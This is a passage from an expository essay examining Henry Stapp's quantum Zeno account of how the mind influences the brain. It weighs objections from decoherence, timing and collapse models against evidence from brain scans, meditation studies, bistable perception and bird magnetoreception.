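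Georgiev infers that under decoherence, mental effort can only make the brain leave the intended state sooner, so the mind would do best not to measure at all. This does not follow from the theorem alone. In the simulation without decoherence, an undisturbed electron is certain to be in C at t = π, but one measured every π/8 has a 62% chance of being in A. The measurements raised the electron's entropy and also kept it in place. The theorem means that measurements of this kind cannot undo disorder caused by the surroundings, but the Zeno effect is supposed to work by preventing change.

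The conclusion does hold if the states that the surroundings leave stable also do not change on their own, as is true of the energy states in the simulation. Without mental measurements, the electron's probability of being in A drops to 3/8 when the surroundings first act, and then stays there. Constant mental measurements lower it further, to 1/3, but the surroundings cause most of the drop.

### The dilemma about the pointer basis

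Georgiev's stronger argument uses the pointer basis, the set of states that remain stable under interaction with the surroundings. If the mind asks about those states, its questions are redundant because the surroundings are already making the same measurement. If it asks about other states, the surroundings keep disrupting the state it is trying to hold.

Stapp's templates are clearly of the first kind. In *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics* he says that decoherence and heat affect these nearly classical oscillations as little as they affect the pendulum of a grandfather clock. In the 2008 model he adds that the oscillations at separate sites are parts of one combined state, not alternatives in a superposition, so the usual decoherence between distant alternatives does not arise. Both points are reasonable. But a pendulum resists decoherence because the air and light around it constantly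 carry away information about its position while hardly disturbing its swing, and a mind that registered the same information would hardly disturb it either.

Redundant questions could still slow a change if they came fast enough. The last section described an electron with a coherence time τ of 10 femtoseconds and a 30% chance of crossing from donor to acceptor in a picosecond. If the mind asks which side it is on at regular intervals δ, the rate of crossing is multiplied by

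1 − (τ/δ)(1 − e^(−δ/τ))

| Interval between questions | Chance of crossing in a picosecond |
|---|---|
| No questions | 30% |
| 1 picosecond | 29% |
| 10 femtoseconds | 12% |
| 1 femtosecond | 1.7% |

If the mind asked a question every millisecond, the rate would fall by one part in 100 billion. A superposition of a firing and a resting neuron loses coherence far sooner, so the mind would have to ask much more often to make a substantial difference, at least 10¹⁹ times a second on Tegmark's figures.

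### Is it fair to average over the answers?

Georgiev's theorem and the probability of 1/3 both average over the possible answers. Stapp's second objection was that averaging leaves out collapse, after which the brain is in one definite alternative. Georgiev replies that buying a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning is not a good way to become a millionaire, even though anyone who wins is certain to become one.

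Averaging is the right way to judge whether effort makes an action more likely. Stapp himself says in his second paper of 2000 that to work out the likely effects of a question on behaviour, one must add the contributions of both answers, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging is also a lenient test of his proposal, because the 1/3 for well A includes runs in which the electron left and came back, whereas a template for action has to stay in place the whole time.

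The average leaves out one possibility, because the theorem assumes that the mind's questions do not depend on earlier answers. If the mind found that the electron had jumped to B, it could ask a rapid series of slightly different questions that drag the electron back to A, as in Zeno dragging. If it did this after every jump, the electron would be in A nearly all the time. The average entropy would fall without violating the Born rule, although the mind would be acting much like Maxwell's demon.

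Stapp's theory does not give the mind this power, because the mind controls only when a question is asked. The question is always the one most likely to be answered yes. After a jump to B, that question would be whether the electron is in B, so effort would hold it in the wrong well. If Stapp let the mind choose its questions freely, it would still have to complete each series of questions before the surroundings acted again.

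### How fast would the questions have to be?

The simulation is also unfair to Stapp because it treats decoherence as a sudden, complete jump after each time τ, however often the mind has measured the electron in between. Real decoherence builds up gradually, so frequent measurements might interrupt it.

Ignoring tunnelling, the chance of finding the electron still in A after a time t is

3/8 + (5/8) f(t)

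where f(t) is the fraction of the interference between energy states that remains. If the surroundings have no memory, as Tegmark assumed, then f(t) = e^(−t/τ). If they have the kind of memory Dewan described, f(t) is roughly e^(−(t/τ)²). The table gives the chance that every question during one decoherence time finds the electron in A:

| Questions | Sudden jump | Gradual, no memory | Gradual, with memory |
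|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

If the surroundings have no memory, asking more often does not help keep the electron in A. Its chance of staying there for 24 decoherence times is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is higher than in Georgiev's simulation but still far too small for the effect to work. If the surroundings do have a memory, questions asked at intervals much shorter than that memory lasts can hold the electron in place. Stapp's derivation is correct in that case, even when H includes the surroundings.

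Dewan took this memory to last between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹³ seconds in the fluid inside a neuron. To gain anything from it, the mind would need to ask more than 10 trillion to 100 trillion questions a second. The earlier example of holding a template for half a second used one question per millisecond, which is 10 billion to 100 billion times too slow.

Even that rate would only begin to slow the loss. Tegmark's superposition of a single sodium ion lasts about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. If the loss grows with the square of time on that scale, a mind would need to ask about 2.5 × 10²⁸ questions to have a 90% chance of holding the superposition for half a second.

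The mind would have to pose its questions faster than the fastest source of decoherence acts. Some influences on a neuron last much longer than a molecular collision. For instance, a signal from another cell can affect the neuron's voltage for several milliseconds, and less frequent questions might interrupt a quantum change that depended on such a slow influence. But collisions would keep destroying coherence in the meantime.

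### States that the surroundings cannot disturb

Georgiev allows one exception, the decoherence-free subspace. This is a set of states that the surroundings affect in exactly the same way, so superpositions of them survive.

Suppose two particles can each be on the left or the right, and the surroundings shift the phase of any particle on the right by the same unpredictable angle φ. The states |left, right⟩ and |right, left⟩ each have one particle on the right, so both shift by φ, and a superposition of the two keeps its interference. A superposition of |left, left⟩ and |right, right⟩ loses its interference, because the first state does not shift and the second shifts by 2φ.

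In a subspace protected from decoherence, the Zeno effect would work as it does in an isolated system. Physicists have proposed moving a state into such a subspace and back out later, and Georgiev suggests a future quantum theory of mind might use something similar. Supporters of such a theory would have to explain why the surroundings don't cause decoherence in that part of the brain.

This would be difficult for ions in a neuron. The example works only if φ is the same for both particles, but the effect of a collision with a water molecule varies over a few hundredths of a nanometre, so it would differ between two neighbouring ions. The nuclear spins that Fisher proposed are better isolated, and he estimated that they stay coherent in solution for about a second, which is long enough for a simple decision. A mind might hold such a spin steady and let it influence a neuron only afterwards.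 But that would be a different theory from Stapp's, whose templates are large patterns of electrical activity that constantly leave traces in the surrounding tissue.

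## Would the Zeno effect give a mind control over action?

Even if decoherence is not a problem and a mind can hold a brain state in place by rapidly asking about it, this helps only once the brain is in the state the person wants. Stapp also has to explain how the brain gets into that state.

### Waiting for the right answer

Bourget considers someone deciding whether to lift a little finger. In the version of Stapp's theory that Bourget criticises, the person controls only when the brain faces the question of whether the finger-lifting template is active. If the wrong answer comes up, the person has to let the brain drift before asking again. Bourget sets the chance of the right answer at 0.5 for each attempt, since both options are supposed to be open.

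To estimate how many attempts a person gets, Bourget assumes that the person must be aware of each answer to know whether to hold it. Experiments on perception suggest that two simple experiences must be about 20 to 50 milliseconds apart to seem separate. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet found that people asked to make a spontaneous movement feel the urge about 200 milliseconds before their muscles contract. After corrections, he estimated that they have only about 100 milliseconds of relevant conscious activity before committing to the movement. That allows two to five attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.25 for two attempts and 0.03 for five. Complex conscious states such as intentions may take about 100 milliseconds each. If so, there is time for only one attempt, and half of all simple decisions would fail.

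A failure of this kind would feel like weakness of will, because your finger would lift after you had decided to keep it still. Bourget points out that when people act against their own decisions, they usually have conflicting motives, such as wanting both to be slim and to eat chocolate. Healthy people do not find that a finger lifts three out of every hundred times they decide to keep it still.

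The exact percentages depend on Libet's estimate, which is open to dispute. If people could wait 200 milliseconds, they could make ten attempts 20 milliseconds apart, and all ten would fail only about once in 1,000 decisions. But someone who tried to make 5,000 voluntary movements a day would still fail at about five of them, and the delay before each movement would vary at random.

Stapp could also reject the figure of 0.5. He thinks the brain does most of the preparation for an action, so the chance of a yes might be 0.99 when the situation clearly calls for that action. Two attempts would then both fail in only 1 of 10,000 decisions. But a person who wanted the opposite answer would have just a 5% chance of getting it in five attempts. Raising the probability therefore makes the action reliable by leaving the choice to the brain. The person could let the template fade instead of holding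 it, but chance would again determine what the brain did next.

### Can faster questions help?

In his reply, *Quantum leaps in the philosophy of mind* (2004), Stapp rejects the limit of 20 to 50 milliseconds. Cucu quotes him as saying that the events in a willful effort "all run together" and that we do not perceive them as separate. Stapp sees no reason they could not be a fraction of a millisecond apart. This fairly answers the argument from perception, since a process can have many steps without our experiencing each one.

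But asking more often does not simply give the person more chances, because rapid questions hold a "no" in place just as they hold a "yes". Suppose, for illustration, that the brain's two options behave like the driven qubit described earlier, and that after a no it takes 20 milliseconds for the chance of a yes to climb back to one half. If the next question comes after δ milliseconds, the chance of a yes is

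sin²(πδ/80)

Suppose also that the first question comes 20 milliseconds into the 100 available, when the two answers are equally likely.

| Interval between questions | Chance that a no becomes a yes at the next question | Chance of getting no yes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 50% | 3% |
| 10 milliseconds | 15% | 14% |
| 5 milliseconds | 3.8% | 27% |
| 1 millisecond | 0.15% | 44% |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 0.0015% | 49% |

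When the questions are asked very rapidly, the first answer is almost always final, and it is wrong half the time. If trying harder means asking the questions faster, it would make changing one's mind more difficult.

Stapp could avoid this by having the mind ask its questions slowly until it gets a yes, and then ask faster. Bourget's own version of the model has two rates, but he doubts that any switch in the brain could behave randomly when measured every 50 milliseconds and stay still when measured every 20. In the qubit model, a switch with an even chance of changing after 50 milliseconds has about a 10% chance of changing after 20. Measuring it every 20 milliseconds would keep it from changing for half a second only about 8% of the time.

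A wider gap between the two rates of questioning would work. Suppose the switch takes 1 millisecond to reach an even chance of changing. A person could then make 100 attempts in the time available and would almost certainly get a yes. The mind would need to ask about 3 million questions a second to have a 90% chance of holding that yes for half a second. It would also have to speed up to that rate well within a millisecond of getting the yes, before the switch drifted away.

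This is hard to reconcile with Stapp's reply. In his theory, conscious effort controls the rate of questioning. If the person does not perceive the individual answers, they cannot know from experience when to stop searching and start holding. An automatic process might make the change, but it would then be doing what Stapp says the will does.

Stapp (2014), in *Mind, Brain, and Neuroscience*, later used neuroscience data to calculate how rapidly the mind would have to probe the brain, under the theory, for intentions to have their intended effects. The calculation is not evidence that minds probe the brain at that rate, or at all.

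### Is the explanation circular?

The physicist J. Acacio de Barros has objected that Stapp's theory is circular. Stapp uses measurement to explain how a decision can move a hand. But a physicist who decides to measure an electron's position has to set up the apparatus, usually by hand, so the decision must move the hand before the measurement can take place.

*A Theory of Physically Embodied and Causally Effective Agency* (Laskey, 2018) avoids this problem by proposing that some systems, supposedly including people and other living things, are "reducing agents" that can directly cause collapses in part of their own physical state. A reducing agent does not need hands or an apparatus to measure its own brain, so the explanation no longer assumes the bodily movement it is meant to explain. It does assume a basic power to cause collapses, which Laskey presents as a hypothesis to test.

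Laskey models the agent's action as a pair (d, R), where d is how long the agent waits before the next collapse and R is the measurement it then makes. Physics determines neither, so Laskey attributes both to the agent.

The freedom to choose R gives the agent much more power than the control of timing that Bourget considered. After a no, the agent can use Zeno dragging to move the brain to a yes instead of waiting for the brain to drift. If the agent could do this before the surroundings interfered, Bourget's objection would no longer apply.

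Laskey also describes a model in which Stapp used this kind of dragging to strengthen an electrical oscillation in the brain at 20 cycles a second. Stapp concluded that the necessary rate of questioning was reasonable for a brain, but that rate depends heavily on how strong the oscillation already is. Heat alone would give a 20-cycle oscillator about 300 billion quanta of energy. By a rough calculation, raising its amplitude by 10% with questions about its exact state would take about 30 billion questions for a 90% chance of success, even without decoherence.

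Laskey's theory leaves open what determines the agent's choices. It defines a policy as a rule for choosing d and R based on the previous physical state. If the agent follows a fixed rule, its physical state determines what it will do, and a nonphysical mind would make no difference. If it chooses at random, it has no more control over the choice than over the answers. A dualist will say that the mind chooses for reasons that the physical state does not fix. The mathematics allows such a choice but does not explain how the mind makes it.

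Bourget finds a related conflict within Stapp's theory. Stapp explains the unity of consciousness by tying the content of each experience to the brain state that a collapse produces. Intentions are experiences, so their content should correspond to brain states too. If intentions determine when the next question comes, someone who knew the brain's state could in principle predict the timing without referring to the mind. Stapp could reply that effort is partly independent of the brain, but then he would have to give up the complete correspondence between experiences and brain states.

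### A mind with no quantum state

In ordinary quantum mechanics, whatever makes a measurement is a physical system. The laser pulses in the beryllium experiment had a frequency, a strength and a duration, from which physicists could calculate how well the pulses would distinguish the ions' two levels. The mind in Stapp's theory has no quantum state and does not appear in the brain's Hamiltonian, yet it applies the operation P to the brain. *Mind, Unspecified*, a comment on his 2005 paper, argues that he describes the mind only in everyday psychological terms and so never specifies what interacts with the brain.

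Georgiev has made a similar complaint, adding that if a mind needs no physical properties to act on a brain, any number of minds could be attached to any object. Suppose your mind repeatedly asks your brain whether a template is active, while a second mind asks it about a superposition of active and inactive. In the simplest two-state case, after each of the second mind's questions, your mind's next question would have an even chance of a yes, however often it had asked before. The equations allow this, so Stapp needs a further law that gives each brain one mind and each mind a limited set of questions.

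He has a reason for leaving the mind out of the equations. If the mind had a quantum state, measuring the brain would entangle the two, and the mind would enter a superposition of having received a yes and having received a no. Another observer would then have to collapse that superposition. Von Neumann's "abstract ego" stops this regress because it lies outside the system that quantum mechanics describes. But leaving the mind out means the theory has no way to determine how fast a mind can ask questions or how much of the brain a question can cover, and it needs both to explain action.

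### If consciousness can never be in superposition

Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, consider instead giving consciousness a place in the equations. They assume that each conscious state has a physical correlate, a brain state that occurs exactly when the experience does. In the simplest version of their theory, these correlates can never be in a superposition. When a person looks at a detector in a superposition of two readings, the whole system collapses to a single reading before the brain can enter a superposition of seeing each one. The probability of each reading follows the usual Born rule.

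This removes Stapp's problem of what chooses the question put to the brain, because the question is always which conscious state the brain is in. But it creates what Chalmers and McQueen call the Zeno problem. A rule that forbids superpositions of consciousness has the same effect as measuring consciousness continuously. The Schrödinger equation can take a brain from one conscious state to another only through superpositions of the two, so if every superposition collapses as soon as it begins to form, the brain always returns to the state it was in. A person who fell asleep could never wake up, and if the early universe contained no consciousness, none could have arisen.

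Chalmers and McQueen's way out is to let consciousness enter superpositions briefly. They adapt an existing theory of collapse by the physicist Philip Pearle, which they explain with a gambling game. One player has $60 and the other $40, and they bet a dollar at a time on the toss of a coin until one of them has everything. The first player wins 60% of the time. In the same way, the probabilities in a superposition rise and fall at random until one reaches 100%, and each alternative wins as often as the Born rule requires. In its simplest form, the equation is

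dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. A represents the property that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average value in the current state, dW is random noise, and λ sets the speed of collapse. When the alternatives in a superposition barely differ, A − ⟨A⟩ is small and the ordinary evolution dominates, so a change of experience can begin before the collapse becomes strong.

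For A, Chalmers and McQueen use integrated information theory, which assigns a mathematical structure to each conscious state. They do not endorse the theory, but it is precise enough to put into an equation. Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, had proposed a similar model in which Φ, the theory's measure of how much consciousness a system has, resists superposition. Chalmers and McQueen object that seeing a green screen and seeing a blue one could involve the same amount of consciousness, in which case a superposition of the two would never collapse. They therefore use the full structure of the experience instead of Φ.

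Collapse has to be fast enough to keep superpositions brief but slow enough to let the brain change state. Suppose sleeping and waking were the two states of a driven qubit that would flip in one second if left alone. If superpositions of the two lasted a millisecond, waking would take over three minutes on average. If they lasted a microsecond, it would take more than two days. A real brain is not a simple qubit, and its nearly classical changes might continue despite rapid collapses. So brief superpositions are probably enough to avoid the Zeno problem, although nobody has shown this for a realistic model of the brain.

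Cucu dislikes this solution because it implies that consciousness is sometimes indefinite, if only for an instant. We are never aware of this, and he argues that we could not fail to notice it, since we notice everything else through consciousness. His claim seems too strong. People cannot perceive two flashes a few milliseconds apart as separate, so there is little reason to expect them to detect an indefinite experience that lasts a microsecond.

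Cucu prefers the view that consciousness changes in discrete jumps. When an interaction between its physical correlate and another system is about to produce a superposition, the brain's quantum state collapses at once. The collapse need not restore the old conscious state, because the Born rule may also give some probability to a new one. Our experience would then be a series of definite states, perhaps with no noticeable gaps.

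But the new state's probability starts at zero and takes time to grow. If the collapse comes immediately, the new state has zero probability under the Born rule, and consciousness remains frozen. If it comes slightly later, a short superposition has occurred after all, as in Chalmers and McQueen's solution. Cucu's jumps would work if some new law could take the brain to a sizeable superposition in a single step. He mentions that consciousness might follow a different law but does not know what it would be.

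Even if one of these solutions succeeds, a mind could cause a collapse without controlling its result. In Chalmers and McQueen's model, the Born rule still gives the odds of each result, whatever the person wants.

### Letting values influence the answers

Stapp addresses this problem more directly in his 2017 book, *Quantum Theory and Free Will*. According to Cucu, Stapp lets the mind choose which question to ask, as he did in 1999, but he also proposes that nature's answers have reasons and are not random. These reasons involve a "biasing of nature's choices in favor of choices that advance the personal values" of whoever is asking.

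This would largely solve Bourget's problem. If a person's values raised the chance of the desired answer from 0.5 to 0.99, two attempts would both fail in only one of 10,000 decisions. The same bias could favour either lifting the finger or keeping it still, so the brain would not have to lean towards the action in advance.

The 2017 theory also gives up the main advantage Stapp's theory had over Beck and Eccles's, which was that the mind could act without changing the probabilities. Cucu says it may well break the Born rule, a possibility Stapp had emphatically ruled out in earlier work. By the earlier test of five standard deviations, about 26 answers would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 99% in the probability of a favourable answer. The Zeno effect would also become much less important, since a mind that could count on favourable answers would not need to ask millions of questions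 a second to keep a template in place.

Cucu reports another proposal from the same book, that many "no" answers can occur without any time passing, so a person would never have to wait. But under the ordinary rules, repeating a question immediately always gives the same answer, because the state has had no time to change. The mind could avoid this by asking a different question in between. In the electron example, it could alternate between asking whether the electron is on the left and making the "plus" test, which restores an even chance each time, until it found the electron on the left. This would obey the Born rule without any bias toward the desired answer. For a brain, though, the question in between would be about a superposition of acting and not acting, which is very different from the nearly classical questions that Stapp relied on to deal with decoherence.

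Cucu thinks that building personal values into a physical theory raises insurmountable difficulties. Such a theory would need a law connecting what someone values to the probability of each physical result, and Stapp does not provide one. A person's values can also conflict, as when someone wants both to stay slim and to eat chocolate. Nature would have to weigh these values against each other to favour one result. In this version of the theory, nature would therefore do most of what we ordinarily mean by making a decision.

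## What evidence has been offered, and what would test the proposals?

In support of their theories, Eccles cited brain scans that measured blood flow in people who imagined moving, and Stapp cited scans of people who deliberately changed their own thoughts or emotions. Later studies of meditators, ambiguous pictures and a protein in birds' eyes are also relevant to the Zeno effect.

### Blood flow during imagined movement

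Active cortex uses more oxygen, and its blood flow rises in proportion. In *Supplementary motor area and other cortical areas in organization of voluntary movements*, Roland, Larsen and colleagues used blood flow to map activity in 254 regions of cortex in 28 patients with no major neurological defects while they rested, planned learned hand movements and carried them out. When the patients only imagined a sequence of finger movements, blood flow rose in the supplementary motor area, which helps to organise movement, but not in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles. In a companion study of 19 patients, *Different cortical areas in man in organization of voluntary movements*, Roland, Skinhøj and colleagues found that blood flow in the supplementary motor area also rose when people moved a hand through a maze or drew a spiral in the air.

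Eccles took the imagined movements as evidence that a mental intention acts on the supplementary motor area first. But the patients were following instructions, so their brains had already processed speech and recalled the sequence. The method could not show which activity came first, because each measurement averaged blood flow over most of a minute. Lassen and Ingvar point out in *Brain regions involved in voluntary movements as revealed by radioisotopic mapping* that it also covered only one side of the brain.

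*Activation of the supplementary motor area during voluntary movement in man* (1979) reports that counting silently activated no particular area of cortex, while counting aloud strongly activated the supplementary motor area. Yet silent counting is as much a voluntary mental act as imagining a finger movement. The most likely explanation is that the method missed weak or widespread activity, in which case it is a poor guide to where intentions act.

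Blood flow also cannot show how synapses release transmitter. Each region was roughly a square centimetre of cortex, which contains something like 200 billion synapses. Flow would rise whether a mind raised their release probabilities or other neurons sent them more impulses.

### Therapy and emotional control

Stapp's case begins with research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 1996 Jeffrey Schwartz's group published brain scans of nine patients before and after about ten weeks of behavioural and cognitive therapy. Glucose use in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, fell more in patients who improved than in those who did not. When the group combined these results with those of nine patients from an earlier study, they found that activity in the caudate, the thalamus and part of the frontal cortex had been closely correlated before treatment, and that the correlation weakened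 in patients who responded.

Schwartz and colleagues also cite studies of emotion. In one from 2001, ten men watched erotic films and tried on some trials to suppress their arousal. In another, from 2002, 15 women reinterpreted upsetting photographs. Both studies found more activity in prefrontal cortex when people regulated their emotions, and less in regions involved in the emotional response. A 2003 study scanned 12 people with a phobia of spiders before and after therapy, and compared them with 13 people without the phobia. Film of spiders produced unusual activity in the patients' prefrontal cortex and parahippocampal gyrus, a region involved in memory, before therapy but not after.

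Schwartz and colleagues accept that brain activity may fully explain a passive reaction to a frightening picture. They think active regulation is different because it requires an effort that one cannot describe in purely material terms. They call it "semantically inconsistent and clinically counterproductive" to describe the result as the brain changing itself. They add that therapy works only if patients believe in their own efforts.

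The scans give little support to this distinction. An instruction to regulate an emotion reaches the brain through the ears or eyes, and Schwartz and colleagues themselves report that every study up to then had found prefrontal activity during regulation. A materialist can say that this activity is the effort, or produces it, and that it changes the other regions through ordinary connections between neurons. On that view the effort is still real and effective, so a therapist can truthfully encourage a patient to make it. In the group's earlier study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, published in 1992, caudate activity fell in patients who responded to the antidepressant fluoxetine as well as in those who responded to therapy.

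In an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and colleagues say that effortful action gives experimenters two variables to control, the intention and the amount of effort. Varying the effort would be a good experiment if the rest of the brain could be kept the same, but asking a person to try harder also changes the person's brain.

### Meditators who can hold an image steady

In binocular rivalry, each eye views a different picture, and most people see one and then the other, switching every few seconds. This suits Stapp's theory because the pictures stay the same while the experience changes, and a person can try to keep seeing one of them.

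Carter, Presti and colleagues, in *Meditation alters perceptual rivalry in Tibetan Buddhist monks*, tested 76 monks with 5 to 54 years of training and reported rivalry results from 23. The monks wore goggles that showed horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other. Meditating on compassion did not change how often the image switched. After "one-point" meditation, which involves concentrating on a single object, half the monks reported much longer periods between switches. Three said the image stayed completely stable throughout five minutes of this meditation.

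The monks also did well at a second task, in which stationary dots vanish from awareness against a moving background. Before any meditation, the dots stayed invisible to them for 4.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds for 61 people who had never meditated. The paper reports a t-value of 2.8 for this difference and a probability below 0.001, but that t-value corresponds to a probability of about 0.005 at best. One monk with 25 years of intense retreat practice kept the dots out of sight for 723 seconds when he tried to.

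These results depend on what the monks said they saw, a limitation that a newer experiment partly removes. Slagter, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *Control over conscious perception through meditation*, showed flickering images to 26 advanced meditators and used electrical recordings from the scalp to track which image each person was seeing. The meditators reported fewer switches both when they concentrated on the current image and when they attended openly to everything they experienced. Some held one image for up to 180 seconds, and the first analyses of the recordings confirmed that some meditators saw a single image for exceptionally long periods.

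So training probably gives some people unusual control over what they see. Stapp's theory and ordinary neuroscience both predict that effort should prolong an image. On a common account, the neurons representing one image suppress those representing the other until the first group tires, and attention can strengthen either group. Carter and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which prefrontal regions influence perception. Slagter and colleagues found that, without meditation, reports closely matched recordings. This also fits the explanation, since a stable experience appears to go with a stable pattern of brain activity.

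### Borrowing the mathematics of the Zeno effect

A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. In *Quantum Zeno Features of Bistable Perception*, Atmanspacher, Filk and Römer model this flipping as a quantum system with two states and treat each act of perception as a measurement. They do not claim that the brain process is quantum. Their argument does not use Planck's constant, and they say the process resembles a quantum one because a very complicated system has been reduced to two states.

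Their "Necker-Zeno" model relates three times:

T ≈ t₀²/ΔT

T is how long an orientation typically lasts, ΔT is the time between observations, and t₀ is how long a switch would take if nobody observed the cube. The model uses 3 seconds for T and 30 milliseconds for ΔT, the shortest interval at which people can reliably tell which of two events came first. This gives a t₀ of 300 milliseconds, roughly how long a stimulus takes to become conscious.

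They also tested their formula against experiments in which the cube repeatedly disappeared. They took t₀ to be the length of the blank intervals and found that the formula fitted the results well with a ΔT of 70 milliseconds. But that is more than twice their original figure. The simplest version of the model also predicts the wrong spread of durations. With observations every 70 milliseconds and a T of 3 seconds, each observation has about a 1.6% chance of finding a switch, however long the current orientation has lasted. Very short durations should therefore be the most common, but the measured ones cluster around 3 seconds.

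In *Quantum formalism to describe binocular rivalry*, Manousakis (2007) gets a peak by grouping the observations into bursts. To match one set of measurements, Manousakis used an oscillation with a period of 6.2 seconds and bursts lasting 0.28 seconds, about 0.9 seconds apart. Other data required other values. Like the Necker-Zeno model, this model describes the experience and does not identify a quantum system in the brain. Manousakis also says the aim is not to show that classical models of rivalry fail.

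The two models predict different effects when the picture disappears at intervals. In the Necker-Zeno model, the duration grows with the square of the blank interval. Manousakis assumes that the process freezes during each blank, so the duration grows in a straight line. Suppose the picture appears for 0.3 seconds at a time, and each image would last 3 seconds with continuous viewing:

| Blank interval (seconds) | Necker-Zeno duration (seconds) | Manousakis duration (seconds) |
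|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 1 | 14 | 13 |
| 2 | 57 | 23 |

Both papers cite the same 1966 experiment as agreeing with their predictions, which suggests the data do not constrain the models very tightly. A third model, in *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), produces the same general kind of switching using tunnelling through a barrier instead of the Zeno effect.

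Stapp (2007), in *The Quantum-Classical and Mind-Brain Linkages*, nevertheless calls Manousakis's success the first quantitative indication that von Neumann's theory works for brain dynamics. Stapp represents the two images as two coupled oscillations, and argues that questions a few milliseconds apart can hold one of them in place if Ce is less than about 1, where C is the radius of the oscillation and e is the strength of the coupling. If C is a million, as Stapp has estimated, the coupling must be so weak that the oscillations would take at least an hour and three-quarters to exchange their energy unobserved. In Manousakis's fit, the unobserved state passes from one image to the other in about 1.6 seconds, which implies a coupling some 4,000 times stronger. The fit therefore does not support Stapp's mechanism, even if it does describe the brain.

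A study of effort is more troublesome for Stapp. In *EEG correlates of cognitive time scales in the Necker-Zeno model*, Kornmeier, Friedel and colleagues (2017) asked meditators and non-meditators either to watch a Necker cube passively or to hold on to one orientation. They used the delay of a brain wave as a measure of t₀. The delay and the duration of each orientation differed between the conditions and between the groups, but ΔT stayed constant. In Stapp's theory, effort makes the mind ask its questions faster, which should shorten ΔT. The study did not find this shortening, but that does not refute Stapp, because the Necker-Zeno model is not his theory.

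Filk, in *Non-classical correlations in bistable perception?*, proposes a stricter test of the Necker-Zeno model based on temporal Bell inequalities, which limit how strongly observations at different times can be correlated. In a common version, one scores an orientation as +1 or −1 at three times and averages the products for each pair of times. If the person always sees one definite orientation, and checking does not affect it, then

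C₁₂ + C₂₃ − C₁₃ ≤ 1

A two-state quantum system can reach 1.5. But asking people what they see may change what they see next, which could break the limit without any quantum effect. A convincing violation would be remarkable, but it would concern states of perception and would not show that neurons are in superpositions.

### A Zeno effect in the magnetic sense of birds

Many migratory birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, possibly with a protein in the eye called cryptochrome. Reactions in this protein can produce a radical pair, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The electrons' spins combine into either a "singlet" or a "triplet" state. As *What Computational Simulations Tell Us about Cryptochromes in Magnetoreception* explains, magnetic interactions with nearby atomic nuclei mix these states, and the two states lead to different chemical products. A magnetic field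 can change the mixing, and therefore how much of each product forms.

*Quantum Zeno Effect Underpinning the Radical-Ion-Pair Mechanism of Avian Magnetoreception* (2008) proposed that the Zeno effect plays a role in birds' magnetic sense. Denton, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetosensitivity of tightly bound radical pairs in cryptochrome*, applied the idea to the pair formed by a flavin (a light-absorbing molecule in the protein cryptochrome) and superoxide, a charged form of oxygen. The two are about 0.46 nanometres apart, so their electrons affect each other roughly 1,000 times more strongly than the Earth's magnetic field affects either. Researchers had expected this to make the pair insensitive to the field.

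In the simulations, sensitivity returns if the singlet state reacts very quickly. The reaction in effect acts as a repeated measurement of whether the pair is in the singlet state. In the simplest two-state case, the field and the nuclei mix the triplet with the singlet at a rate Ω, and the singlet reacts at a much faster rate k. The triplet then disappears at a rate of about Ω²/k, so speeding up the reaction makes the triplet last longer. The direction of the magnetic field determines which triplet states can reach the singlet, so the yield depends on which way the bird is facing.

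| Simulation | Largest change in yield with direction |
|---|---|
| One nucleus, ideal position, no noise | 48% |
| The same with strong random magnetic noise | about 1% |
| Realistic model, superoxide well placed | 8% |
| Realistic model, superoxide badly placed | 1.2% |
| Five nuclei | 0.6–0.8% |

Even the last figure is well above the 0.01% or so that theorists predict for a better-accepted radical pair. But this is a simulation, and Denton and colleagues say that no direct experimental evidence yet supports the effect in fields as weak as the Earth's, and that it is unclear whether the protein can hold superoxide still enough throughout the reaction. *Chirality-bolstered quantum Zeno effect enhances radical pair-based magnetoreception* (2025) adds chirality, the handedness of molecules, to the idea.

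If experiments confirmed the effect, they would show that a Zeno effect can occur in a warm protein and matter to an animal, refuting the claim that warmth alone makes it impossible. They would lend little support to Stapp's proposal, because electron spins are far better protected from molecular collisions than the positions of ions. The mechanism requires the spins to stay coherent for about 700 nanoseconds, some 70 million times longer than Tegmark's superposition of a single sodium ion would last. A chemical reaction measures the spins, at a rate set by chemistry. Stapp would still need a protected state that controls action, and a reason to think that effort can change how often that state is measured.

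### Can an experiment rule out collapse by consciousness?

Stapp's theory assumes that consciousness causes collapse. The review *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) calls this hypothesis discredited and notes that the physicist Eugene Wigner gave it up after learning about decoherence. But decoherence does not select an outcome, so it cannot refute the hypothesis by itself.

In 2011 Yu and Nikolić argued that existing experiments had refuted the hypothesis that consciousness causes collapse. They considered pairs of photons in which one photon carries information about which of two slits its partner came from. They reasoned that if only consciousness causes collapse, the partner should produce an interference pattern as long as nobody is aware of that information. De Barros and Oas (2016), in *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, point out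 that quantum mechanics predicts no pattern in this arrangement, whether or not anyone is aware of the information. To see a pattern, an experimenter has to erase the information by recombining the first photon's two possible paths, and then sort the partner's detections according to where the first photon ended up.

They then describe what a valid test would require. Suppose someone trains a cockroach to move its left antenna when a photon reaches its left eye, and its right antenna when one reaches its right eye. Each movement makes a device emit a new photon from the corresponding side of a sealed box. The experimenter sends in a photon in a superposition of left and right. If nothing inside the box causes a collapse, the new photon should also come out in a superposition. If the cockroach is conscious and its consciousness causes collapse, the new photon should come out definitely on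 one side.

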